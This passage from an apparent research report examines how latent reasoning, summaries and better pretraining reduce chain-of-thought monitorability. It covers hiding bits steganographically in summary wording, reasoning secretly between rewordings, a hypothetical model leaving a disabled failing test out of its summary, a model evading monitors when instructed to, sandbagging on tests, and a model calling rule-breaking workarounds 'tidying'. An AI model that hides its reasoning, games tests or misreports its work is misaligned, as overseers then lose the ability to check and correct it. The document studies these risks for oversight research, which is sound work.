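500 × 5,160 = 2,580,000 operations.

If they are reports, it is

10,000 × 5,160 = 51,600,000 operations.

These figures leave out the passes that write the summaries. The table shows the effect of changing the interval.

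| Latent steps between summaries | Summaries | Longest hidden path, as bottlenecks | Longest hidden path, as reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 258,000 | 51.6 million |
| 500 | 20 | 2.58 million | 51.6 million |
| 5,000 | 2 | 25.8 million | 51.6 million |

Asking for reports more often gives people more to read but doesn't shorten the hidden path. Bottlenecks do shorten it, so a plan that takes more than 500 steps to work out has to pass through the text at least once.

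Even so, 2.58 million operations is about 150 times the maximum of 17,000 that Sheffield and colleagues gave for any open-weight model with a readable chain of thought. To stay below 17,000, the 60-layer model could take only two latent steps before each summary, for a total of 15,480 operations including the pass that writes the summary's first word.

If the developer deletes the last vector but keeps the stored keys and values, the bottleneck barely shortens the path of hidden computation. A result from layer 30 before the summary can still reach layer 31 after it, then continue through the new vectors. The path loses about one pass at each of the 19 handovers, leaving about 51.5 million operations.

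### How a true bottleneck can fail

Even when only the text is carried forward, a model can reason steganographically by hiding information in its wording. If one token in ten offers a free choice between two wordings, as in the earlier example, a 200-token summary can hide 20 bits. That is far too little to pass on a long calculation, but a model that had already settled on a few possible plans would need only a few bits to record which one it was following.

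Latent steps could also make such a code easier to use. A model that reasons in text has one pass to choose each word, while this model has 500 steps to prepare a summary and another 500 to decode it. If the code worked, the model's hidden reasoning could continue through all 10,000 steps, although its official depth would still be 2.58 million.

Short summaries might even encourage codes. Sheffield and colleagues mention a theoretical argument that a tight limit on what a model can pass on rewards it for packing more information into each token, but they don't know whether this outweighs the opposing arguments. The earlier reasons for doubting that models will learn codes still apply, but one is weaker here, because 200 tokens may not give a model room to write down everything it could put in a full chain of thought.

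A second model could reword each summary before the first continues. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a strong version in which the second model also replaces details with no clear source, such as an unexplained 20-digit number. Frequently rewording an ordinary chain of thought takes a lot of extra computation because the software has to recompute its stored keys and values. With periodic summaries, the software has to discard them anyway, and there are only 20 short texts to reword.

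But rewording protects less when it is this infrequent. As Sheffield and colleagues warn, a model can reason secretly between rewordings and then state the result in plain language, which a good rewording will preserve. For example, an accurate rewording of "Next I'll check the backup server" keeps its meaning but doesn't reveal the reason for the check. It is also hard to choose a rewriter, because a weak model may miss something important, while a copy of the original model might help it hide things.

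Longer summaries have a different weakness. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a tool to turn a model's vectors into blocks of text and back, then passes every reasoning step through that text. About 7,700 tokens could in theory hold every bit of one vector. If the blocks are long enough to rebuild the vectors almost perfectly, the text is just another way of storing them, and its apparent meaning may have nothing to do with the reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues therefore don't count such text as a readable point, even though it is made of ordinary words.

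### What a summary can leave out

A summary with no hidden code can still leave out most of the reasoning. At 17 bits per token, a 200-token summary holds at most 3,400 bits. At about 136 bits per vector, which was enough for DiffusionGemma, 500 vectors would hold 68,000 bits, or 20 times as much. Much of this would be intermediate working that nobody needs in order to know the result, but someone who wants to know why the model chose one approach over another may need it.

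The model also has to choose what to mention. Suppose it spends 480 steps on the date parser and 20 on deciding to switch off a test that keeps failing. "I rewrote the parser and all the active tests pass" would be true, but it would leave out the disabled test, which a monitor most needs to know about. A summary of the main work tends to omit brief decisions, even serious ones. People can ask whether the model changed any tests, but they have to think of the question and rely on the model to answer honestly.

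Training can make these omissions worse if people or other models rate the summaries, because the model learns to write summaries that get good ratings. Google's accidental penalty had a similar effect on a chain of thought, even though the model could use that chain to reach its answer. A summary that is only a report plays no part in later computation, so the model can leave out an awkward sentence without hurting its later work. A summary that acts as a bottleneck gives the model some reason to be informative, because the next stretch of computation will lack whatever the summary omits.

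Some evidence suggests that this reason matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks that they could do well only with written reasoning. However, those models wrote out a full chain of thought, and a model that wrote only a summary every 500 steps would leave much more of its work unwritten. Sheffield and colleagues expect ordinary training pressures against visible misbehaviour to harm monitoring much more when a model can reason at length without writing. Nobody has tested this on a large latent reasoning model.

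A model may also be unable to describe accurately how it reached a result, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly described its addition as carrying the 1. A latent reasoning model could still attend to its vectors while writing a summary, so in principle it could learn to describe them accurately. But training this directly would require correct descriptions as examples, and people can't write those for vectors they can't read. Rewarding summaries that sound plausible would instead train the model to write plausible summaries, whether or not they are accurate.

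### Summaries shown to users

AI companies already give users summaries instead of raw chains of thought. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, but AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) explains that Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the reasoning by default and provides a summary only if developers ask for one.

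These summaries report on the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, a different model writes them, and the model that did the reasoning never sees them. OpenAI's system also keeps the summary separate from what the model uses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows a sample from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a short readable note about adding a diagram appears beside a block of encrypted reasoning. Codex sends both back with its next request, and OpenAI's server can decrypt the full reasoning for the model to use.

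A user of these products is in much the same position as someone reading a latent reasoning model's reports. The company, however, can decrypt the hidden reasoning and monitor it as text. A separate model can also summarise that text, which avoids relying on the reasoning model's account of itself, although the summary can only include what the chain contains. With latent reasoning, a separate summariser would first have to interpret the vectors.

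### Summaries that replace an agent's memory

Compaction is closer to a bottleneck. A model's context window limits how many tokens it can process at once, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Bolin writes that in the first version of compaction in Codex, the user typed a command, the model summarised the conversation, and Codex used that summary as the input for later turns. Because the summary was text, compaction added nothing to the model's opaque serial depth.

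Codex now compacts conversations automatically through a special OpenAI service, which returns a shorter list of items to replace the old conversation. One of these items is encrypted. In its developer guide, OpenAI describes the encrypted item as carrying forward "key prior state and reasoning" and as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", but also calls it a summary that the model produces. It may therefore be ordinary text that OpenAI has encrypted. If so, OpenAI can read it even though customers can't, and it adds no opaque depth.

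If the item instead held vectors, it would be an opaque memory. Suppose the 60-layer model reasoned in ordinary text but compacted its history into vectors 20 times, using one pass each time. The hidden path would be about 20 passes long, or roughly 103,000 operations. That is far less than the 51.6 million from latent reasoning at every step, but it would grow with every compaction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the depth of a system with this kind of memory as unbounded, unless something limits how often the system writes to it.

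Developers have a practical reason to pass on more than a short text. *Scroll* (2026), a blog post about a memory system for agents, reports that the system scored 73.1 on a test of very long memory, but only 19.9 when it kept summaries and discarded the original records. The account is secondhand, and relying on summaries would hurt performance less in most work than in a test of memory for details. Still, a drop that large suggests that passing on only a short text could make a system perform much worse.

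The full system avoids this loss without vectors by keeping the original records outside the context window and looking things up when it needs them. If those records are text, people can read them too. A latent reasoning model has no text record of its hidden steps, so its developer would have to choose between losing the details and keeping them as vectors.

### Models that omit what influenced them

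To test whether a model leaves out something important, researchers can plant an influence on its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models questions with misleading hints, then checked whether the models that followed a hint mentioned it in their chains of thought. According to Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't, with acknowledgement rates as low as 25%.

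Young extended the method to 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint, including a professor's supposed preference for a certain answer and leaked or unauthorised information. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

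| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

When the chain of thought contained such words, the answer left them out 63% of the time. Models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used them in 93% of its chains and in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B used them in the chain but not the answer in just 19.6% of cases. Across models, this happened in 62.7% of cases when the hint was leaked or unauthorised information, compared with 38.7% when it was a professor's opinion.

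Searching for words is crude because a model can write "professor" without admitting that it relied on the professor, or admit it in words that aren't on the list. Young's companion paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), used a language model to judge the chains from the same experiment. By that measure, models acknowledged the professor's influence in 53.9% of cases, although the word search had found a match in about 97% of those chains. For hints based on an earlier answer, the judge's figure was only 35.5%. The 11.8% of cases with no mention anywhere therefore probably underestimates how often models hide an influence.

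The final answers in this experiment resemble periodic summaries in some ways, since a model writes both for people after a longer stretch of reasoning. The 63% is therefore a reason to be cautious about such summaries. But nobody asked these models to summarise their reasoning or list what had influenced them, and an answer to a multiple-choice question is often short. A model asked for a full account would probably mention more.

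A hint is also a small influence that a model can follow with little work, so the results are weaker evidence about whether a model could keep a plan of several thousand steps out of its summaries. If the summary is a bottleneck, the model would have to hide the plan in the text at every handover, but if the summary is only a report, the model could omit the plan as easily as a hint.

Researchers could run the same test on a latent reasoning model by planting a hint and checking whether the model's summaries include it. If the summaries didn't mention it, the result would be harder to interpret. Young could often show that a model had written about the hint in its reasoning and then left it out of the answer. When the reasoning is in vectors, researchers would first have to find out whether the hint appeared in them at all.

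## How much current models work out without writing it down

Every language model, even one that doesn't pass vectors to itself, does some work that people can't read between reading a question and writing the first token of its answer. Opaque serial depth only sets a limit on this work, so researchers test how much a trained model gets done by giving it problems and making it answer immediately. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could immediately solve about half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person half an hour.

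### How to measure a no-CoT time horizon

A score of 50% means little unless you know how hard the questions were, so the no-CoT time horizon expresses difficulty as the time people need. Without writing any reasoning, a model with a horizon of 3 minutes solves about half of the tasks that take people 3 minutes. The model needs far less time, because it produces a one-token answer in a single forward pass.

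In June 2026, Gould and colleagues published *Think Fast*, which measured these horizons with more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers estimate how long each question takes a person.
2. The model answers without reasoning. On most of the benchmarks the answer is a single token, so the model can't use it as working space. Others ask for something longer, such as a program, which leaves some room for working.
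3. The researchers remove the credit that a model would get by guessing. On questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%, a raw score of 62.5% counts as 50%.
4. They fit a curve that relates success to human time, giving every benchmark the same weight however many questions it has.

The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ),

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If s is 1, the model solves 80% of the tasks that take a quarter of the horizon and 20% of those that take four times the horizon. A smaller s makes the curve flatter.

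For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the horizon was about 3 minutes, with a 95% interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Horizons had doubled about once a year, and Gould and colleagues expected them to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

### What GPT-6 Astra can do in one pass

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Four days later, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up to *Think Fast*, tested it on 37 of the benchmarks. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. The table shows some of the results.

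| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku | 3% | 15% |

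Many of the largest gains came on tasks whose steps depend on each other. Claude 3.5 Haiku could take two steps in one pass, going from Dallas to Texas to its capital, Austin. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. The improvement was uneven, though. Astra still failed most sudoku and KenKen puzzles, which people often solve by trying a number and working through the consequences, and it did only about as well as GPT-5.5 on tests of writing and reading hidden messages.

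The test conditions were not identical for the two models. Astra has no public setting that turns reasoning off, so the researchers used the lowest setting and told it to answer immediately, and it wrote essentially no reasoning. That instruction was worded differently from the one given to earlier models and helped Astra answer without reasoning, so the wording may account for some of the gain. It probably doesn't account for much, because OpenAI saw the same change in its own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the set of tasks Astra can do with reasoning blocked is "greatly expanded" compared with earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate number, where the model can't move its working into the answer.

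### Estimating Astra's horizon with invented benchmarks

These scores were hard to turn into a time horizon because parts of the test had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, but it failed most KenKen puzzles, which take people little time. Human working time therefore predicted Astra's success poorly, and the fitted curve was nearly flat (s = 0.276).

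On the 31 benchmarks with one-token answers, that curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an interval that started at 13 minutes and had no useful upper bound. It also implied that Astra would solve 80% of one-minute tasks and 20% of tasks that take a person about 380 hours. The 20% figure isn't credible, so the curve is a poor guide to long tasks.

The researchers therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks, each with 500 questions that would take people from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. These zeros lowered the curve for questions that take people a long time.

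| Benchmarks used for the curve | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 real ones | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to beyond the range of the tests | 1 minute |
| 31 real and 10 invented ones | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour | 1.5 minutes |

They gave a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, with a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes. A separate calculation left out the benchmarks on which Astra's score hardly varied and gave 9.2 minutes. That is probably too low, because it excludes the tasks Astra does best.

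Readers of the post objected that the answer depends on the invented zeros. Nobody had tested Astra on those tasks, and the curve fitted to the real data doesn't predict that it would fail them all. One reader said they wouldn't be surprised by a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, and preferred to describe Astra's horizon as not well defined but somewhere above 8 minutes. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would presumably score zero on much longer puzzles of the same kind. That is a fair point about sudoku, but it doesn't show that Astra would score zero on long tasks of the kinds it is good at.

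The median horizon depends heavily on the choice of zeros. It was 1.6 hours with one invented benchmark of 32 hours, and 13 minutes with twenty that started at 1 hour. The bottom of the interval stayed between 6 and 11 minutes in every version tested. The evidence that the horizon is above several minutes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is below an hour.

The 80% horizon avoids most of this problem because it depends on short tasks that the researchers did test. It moved only from 1 minute to 1.5 minutes when they added the zeros. It is a better guide than the half-hour figure to what Astra does reliably without writing.

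As another check, the researchers fitted a curve to the 897 competition mathematics questions alone. They could do this without adding invented ones because Astra's score was neither close to zero nor close to perfect. The median estimate was 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, separately measured 30.9 minutes for Astra on mathematics and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI published this result in the system card with the institute's warning that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the figure.

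The measurements of 24 and 31 minutes are good evidence about mathematics, but the horizon varies widely between subjects. Among the 16 benchmarks with a usable horizon of their own, it ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a test of spotting sabotage from a record of an agent's actions. The median was about 4 minutes, though this again leaves out the tasks Astra had mastered. Nobody has measured a horizon for planning a long deception, and we can't assume it matches the one for mathematics.

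The increase is more certain than its size. The intervals for GPT-5.5 and Astra overlap, but both models answered the same questions, and Astra usually did better. A rise from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 is a factor of 5 to 13, which would take between a little over two years and almost four at one doubling a year. The data behind the yearly doubling ended in April 2026, five months before Astra came out. Astra could be an unusual jump or the start of a faster trend, and one model isn't enough to tell which.

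### Gains from filler tokens

Astra does even better when the prompt contains meaningless text after the question. The researchers appended the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model still had to answer straight away. On competition mathematics, 10 numbers raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, 50 by 6.5, 100 by 9.5 and 500 by 12.4. With 500 numbers, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 89.5%, which more than halved Astra's errors. The benefit had levelled off by 1,000 numbers, where the gain was 11.6 points.

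Filler tokens add only parallel computation, so the mathematics result suggests that Astra splits part of the work on these problems, perhaps by checking several cases at once. Earlier models gained much less from filler. With the same number of filler tokens, DeepSeek V3 gained 3 points on one two-step task and Astra gained 6.5 on competition mathematics, although the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison.

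The gains were smaller on other tests. Five hundred filler numbers added 3.7 points on GPQA Diamond, and 1,000 added 4.5 on a task of computing simple hash functions, which scramble an input by fixed rules. On a test of strategic reasoning with numerical answers, Astra's accuracy fell by 14.2 points with 10 filler numbers and by 7.5 with 1,000, though that test had only 106 questions.

The standard time horizon doesn't include any filler, so it probably understates what Astra can work out silently in some real tasks. An agent often has a lot of routine text in its context after it learns what to do, and the positions of that text may be able to serve the same purpose as the filler numbers. It is not yet known whether Astra uses ordinary text this way. A benchmark that replaced the numbers with real tool output would test this directly.

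### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra's design

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported, citing an unnamed source, that Astra uses recurrent depth, or looped layers. On 2 September, just after the report appeared, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Red Alert* that the technique makes models reveal less of their thinking. On the day of the report, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI said in a blog post that it would deploy the new model with additional chain-of-thought monitoring. In that statement, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied that Astra uses looped layers.

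Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which limits how much depth looping could have added but doesn't rule out looping. For example, if GPT-4 had 100 layers, a new model could run 50 layers four times and have only twice GPT-4's depth. It is also unclear exactly what Pachocki counted. If he counted opaque serial depth, Astra can't be passing unreadable vectors from each token to the next, because its depth would then grow with every token it wrote. If he counted the layers in one pass, his statement doesn't rule that out.

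The system card, published on 3 September, confirmed that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Two days later, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the dispute this caused among safety researchers and noted that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

OpenAI has therefore confirmed that monitorability fell, that Astra can work out much more without writing it down, and that its depth is at most about twice GPT-4's. It hasn't confirmed that Astra loops its layers. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

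Even if the report is right, looping may not have caused the change. OpenAI also changed its pretraining data and reinforcement learning, and either could have improved what Astra does in one pass. The timing can't separate these causes, so researchers would need to compare two models that had the same training and differed only in whether they looped.

The measurements also don't show whether greater depth explains the gain in ability. UK AISI's mathematics horizon rose more than eightfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, while depth has at most about doubled since GPT-4. Even that small change in depth could explain the gain, because a few extra steps may be enough to make a whole class of problems solvable.

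OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It doesn't say the same there about the increase in what Astra can do without reasoning, so the statement doesn't rule out that architecture contributed to that increase.

### How much harder Astra is to monitor

To measure monitorability, OpenAI has Astra do a task and then asks another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to act as a monitor and answer a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a programming task. The score is the share of cases where the behavior occurred that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases where it didn't that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

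When the monitor read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most chain lengths. Most of the difference came from Astra's shorter chains, which often lacked the evidence the monitor needed and were more often empty or nearly empty. The gap was widest at medium reasoning effort, where Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's, and narrowed as the chains grew longer.

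We would expect this from a model that needs its written reasoning less. A better monitor wouldn't help much. A developer might make the model somewhat easier to monitor again by having it reason for longer, but that takes more computation, and a model that has already found the answer may not write anything useful in the extra space.

Length didn't explain the results on two of the tests, one involving destructive actions and the other a patient's opinion about a health question. Even when its chains were as long as its predecessor's, Astra gave reasons that looked independent of the planted influence, although the influence had measurably shifted its answers. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as normal tidying of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

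A monitor given only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this improvement was real, since Astra's final answers mentioned the planted influence more often on two tests. Other gains came from errors by the monitor or the grader. When the monitor had access to everything, as it does in OpenAI's production system, Astra was still generally harder to monitor than its predecessor.

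When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it escaped detection much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did if the monitors read only the reasoning. Monitors that also saw Astra's actions caught most sabotage but were unreliable at detecting when it deliberately did badly on tests.

UK AISI also read Astra's raw reasoning. People could generally understand it, but it was more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It also contained more phrases with no clear meaning, though some would probably make sense to someone who knew the context. The institute had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible in later turns of long tasks. It also found that the summaries OpenAI gives to users were often missing, up to 80% of them on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. An outside monitor that depends on those summaries would have had nothing to read for much of the work.

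OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra can't hide long calculations in its text. If so, the time horizon roughly indicates how difficult secret reasoning can be before Astra has to write some of it down.

The limit applies to each pass, though, and an agent runs many thousands of passes during a long task. Astra could work on the same unwritten question again at every token. It can't easily join these attempts into one long chain of reasoning, because each unwritten step has to happen in a later layer than the one before, and the layers soon run out. But it could write each conclusion in plain, innocent-looking language and continue from there. OpenAI's tests of hidden calculation don't rule this out.

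### Control over the chain of thought

A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor. Developers therefore measure controllability, the share of chains that comply with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, and a low score is reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and none scored above 15.4%. Models often noted in their chains that they were not following the instruction, but still did not correct this.

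Astra's scores are far higher.

| Tester and conditions | Model | Chains that complied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 13 models | 0.1% to 15.4% |
| OpenAI, September 2026, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| Same | GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |
| UK AISI, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| UK AISI, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 93% |

OpenAI and UK AISI got very different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, so their figures aren't on the same scale, but both found a large increase from Sol to Astra. Shorter chains of thought are easier to control, and Astra writes shorter ones. OpenAI therefore compared chains of similar length, and Astra's brevity doesn't fully explain the increase. UK AISI found that Astra's control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning, as earlier models' control had.

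In the March study, larger models had somewhat more control, but reinforcement learning seemed to reduce it. In one open model trained on mathematics, the control score fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Astra's control, however, rose during reinforcement learning, and in September OpenAI was still investigating why. The company is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading its content.

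OpenAI found that models' control over their chain of thought rose with their ability to work without one. A plausible explanation is that a model that has to write out the steps to an answer is limited in how far it can follow other instructions about what to write. If it can find the answer without writing those steps, it is free to write whatever the instructions ask for. The correlation doesn't prove this, because better training could have improved both abilities separately. If the explanation is right, developers can't expect to keep this control low as models get better at working without a written chain.

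Astra's score doesn't show that it alters its reasoning to deceive anyone. The March study acknowledged that a better test would use models that pursue bad goals on their own and check whether they hide those goals. The existing test also covers only a few kinds of control, and a model may be better or worse at the kinds that would matter for monitoring.

### Which parts of training make the difference

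OpenAI looked for the causes more systematically in November. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two things, the ability to work without a chain of thought and control over the chain. Pachocki was one of its authors. The study found this pattern:

| What changed | Effect |
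|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | Better at working without a chain |
| Some changes to the architecture | Better at working without a chain |
| Reinforcement learning | Can give the model more control over its chain |
| Training on text that models wrote | Can give the model more control over its chain |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If those probabilities are 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

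The link between pretraining and unwritten reasoning makes sense, because people often write down a result without showing how they got it. To predict the number after "the total comes to", a model has to do the sum in one pass. Pretraining that improves such predictions also trains the model to compute without writing out the steps.

draganover collected further evidence in December and found a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models, which have had only pretraining, and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. The post concludes that lower perplexity reliably increases this ability. Correlation between released models is weaker evidence than that conclusion needs, since a model with lower perplexity is usually also bigger and has trained on more text. But for a developer who wants to know what to expect from the next model, it may not matter much which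 of these does the work, because they tend to come together.

This finding makes the loss of monitorability harder to prevent than if looping were the only cause. Even a company that decides not to loop its layers can't easily avoid lowering perplexity, because that is the goal of pretraining. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 about new architectures and heavier reinforcement learning, and the November study adds that ordinary progress in pretraining can also reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning.

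The study also shows why outsiders can't easily settle the argument about Astra's architecture. Some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, so looping may have contributed if Astra uses it, but better pretraining can produce the same improvement. OpenAI said in September that architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control. That statement is consistent with either explanation, and it fits the study's finding that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control.

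OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model may be able to solve a problem without writing down its reasoning, or to disguise the reasoning it writes, and yet do neither. Most of Astra's monitorability came back when it wrote longer chains of thought, which supports this caution. OpenAI still concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as it scales them up.

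The detailed figures here mostly describe OpenAI models, and Astra as it was in September 2026, and may not hold for newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. But the decline doesn't seem to be confined to one release. UK AISI warned in May that oversight was likely to become harder without effective intervention. In its pre-release tests of frontier models, it has since tracked the properties that monitors rely on. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

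## How far latent reasoning can be translated back into language

Researchers have studied small models that do school arithmetic by reasoning in vectors, and have recovered the expected calculation in most cases where the model got the answer right. But a number that people can read in a vector may not affect the answer, and newer tools that describe a vector in whole sentences often get the details wrong.

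### The logit lens and probes

The simplest translation tool is the logit lens, also called vocabulary projection. At the end of an ordinary pass, a model scores its final vector h against a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W h).

Each row of W is the stored vector for one token, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The logit lens applies W and softmax to a vector that the model wouldn't normally turn into a word, which gives a ranked list of tokens. Yan used it to find the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct where a sum first appeared.

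In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) looked at which vocabulary tokens best matched the vectors that Coconut and CODI pass from step to step. In one problem, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and the model has to work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her. In a Coconut model based on GPT-2, the top token was 30 (10 × 3) at one position, 40 (5 × 8) three positions later, and 70 (their sum) two positions after that. The tokens 3 and 10 ranked second and third just before the 30, and 5 and 8 did so just before the 40. The top tokens at the positions in between were formatting symbols.

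The logit lens can only detect information that corresponds to single tokens. Even in these arithmetic models, it rarely revealed operators such as + or ×, so a person has to work out how the numbers are related.

A probe can look for something that has no token of its own, such as whether a model is considering a harmful action. A linear probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b by fitting them to vectors that they have already labelled "yes" or "no". They therefore need examples of what they are looking for, and the probe answers only that one question.

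### Replacing vectors to test cause

To test whether a model uses what the logit lens or a probe finds in a vector, researchers change the vector and see what happens to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they replaced Texas with California.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, used a common version of this test, called activation patching:

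1. They run the model on one question and save its activations.
2. They run it on a second question that has a different answer.
3. They run the second question again, but insert some of the saved activations from the first.

The score is 1 − D₃/D₂, where D₂ and D₃ measure how far the model's predictions in the second and third runs are from those in the first. If the distance falls from 2 to 0.5, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the inserted activations fully restored the first run's predictions, and 0 means they did not reduce the distance.

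### Decoding Coconut and CODI

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed their latent vectors. They stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five of the usual six vectors and made the model answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, including ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps to reach the answer they gave with all of them.

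They also trained models that could answer directly, after a written chain of thought, or after vectors, so that all three modes had the same training. On the logic puzzles, these models did almost no better with vectors than when answering directly. This weakens Hao and colleagues' search explanation, though the model might still search to some extent while it reads the question.

On school mathematics, every model needed at least some of its vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched these vectors for the expected solution, working backwards from the answer. At each step, they checked whether the numbers used in a calculation were among the ten top-ranked tokens at an earlier position. Most problems had several valid solutions, and finding any one counted.

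| What they searched for | Found using only numbers in the vectors | Found when numbers from the question also counted |
|---|---|---|
| A valid solution, Coconut on GPT-2, correct answers | 65% | 93% |
| A valid solution, the three other models, correct answers | 8% to 17% | 65% to 71% |
| A valid solution, all four models, wrong answers | not given here | 24% to 36% |
| Solutions to other problems, best of five | not given here | 2% to 8% |

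For three of the four models, the vectors usually held intermediate results such as 30 and 40, but not the numbers that produced them. The last row is meant to show how often the search would succeed by chance. This comparison is lenient because solutions to other problems mostly use different numbers, so counting the numbers in the question does little to raise their success rate. A stricter comparison would keep the question's numbers and change only the intermediate results.

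### Checking a decoded step without knowing the solution

A monitor usually won't have a list of correct solutions, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method that doesn't need one. It takes the top-ranked whole number at each position and looks for calculations that could have produced it from earlier results, numbers at the previous position, or numbers in the question. It then tests each candidate calculation by changing the question.

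In Carmen's problem, the 40 could come from 5 × 8 or from 30 + 10. If we change the 8 sudokus to 9, the first calculation gives 45 and the second still gives 40. If the top number at that position changes to 45, the model is probably multiplying 5 by the number of sudokus. The researchers tried three such changes for each step, then linked the confirmed steps into a chain that ended in the model's answer.

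When Coconut with GPT-2 answered correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete chain in 93% of cases if they required at least one of the three changes to work for each step, 84% if they required two, and 67% if they required all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. They suggest that the model skips steps when it answers wrongly, which leaves fewer steps to find and makes a mistake more likely.

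The test itself probably explains some of the gap. If the model miscalculates 5 × 9 as 44, the step fails the check even if the method identified it correctly, and a model that got the original problem wrong is more likely to make another mistake. The earlier search for known solutions was also at a disadvantage on wrong answers, because it began by looking for the correct answer among the model's top ten tokens and found it in only about half of these cases.

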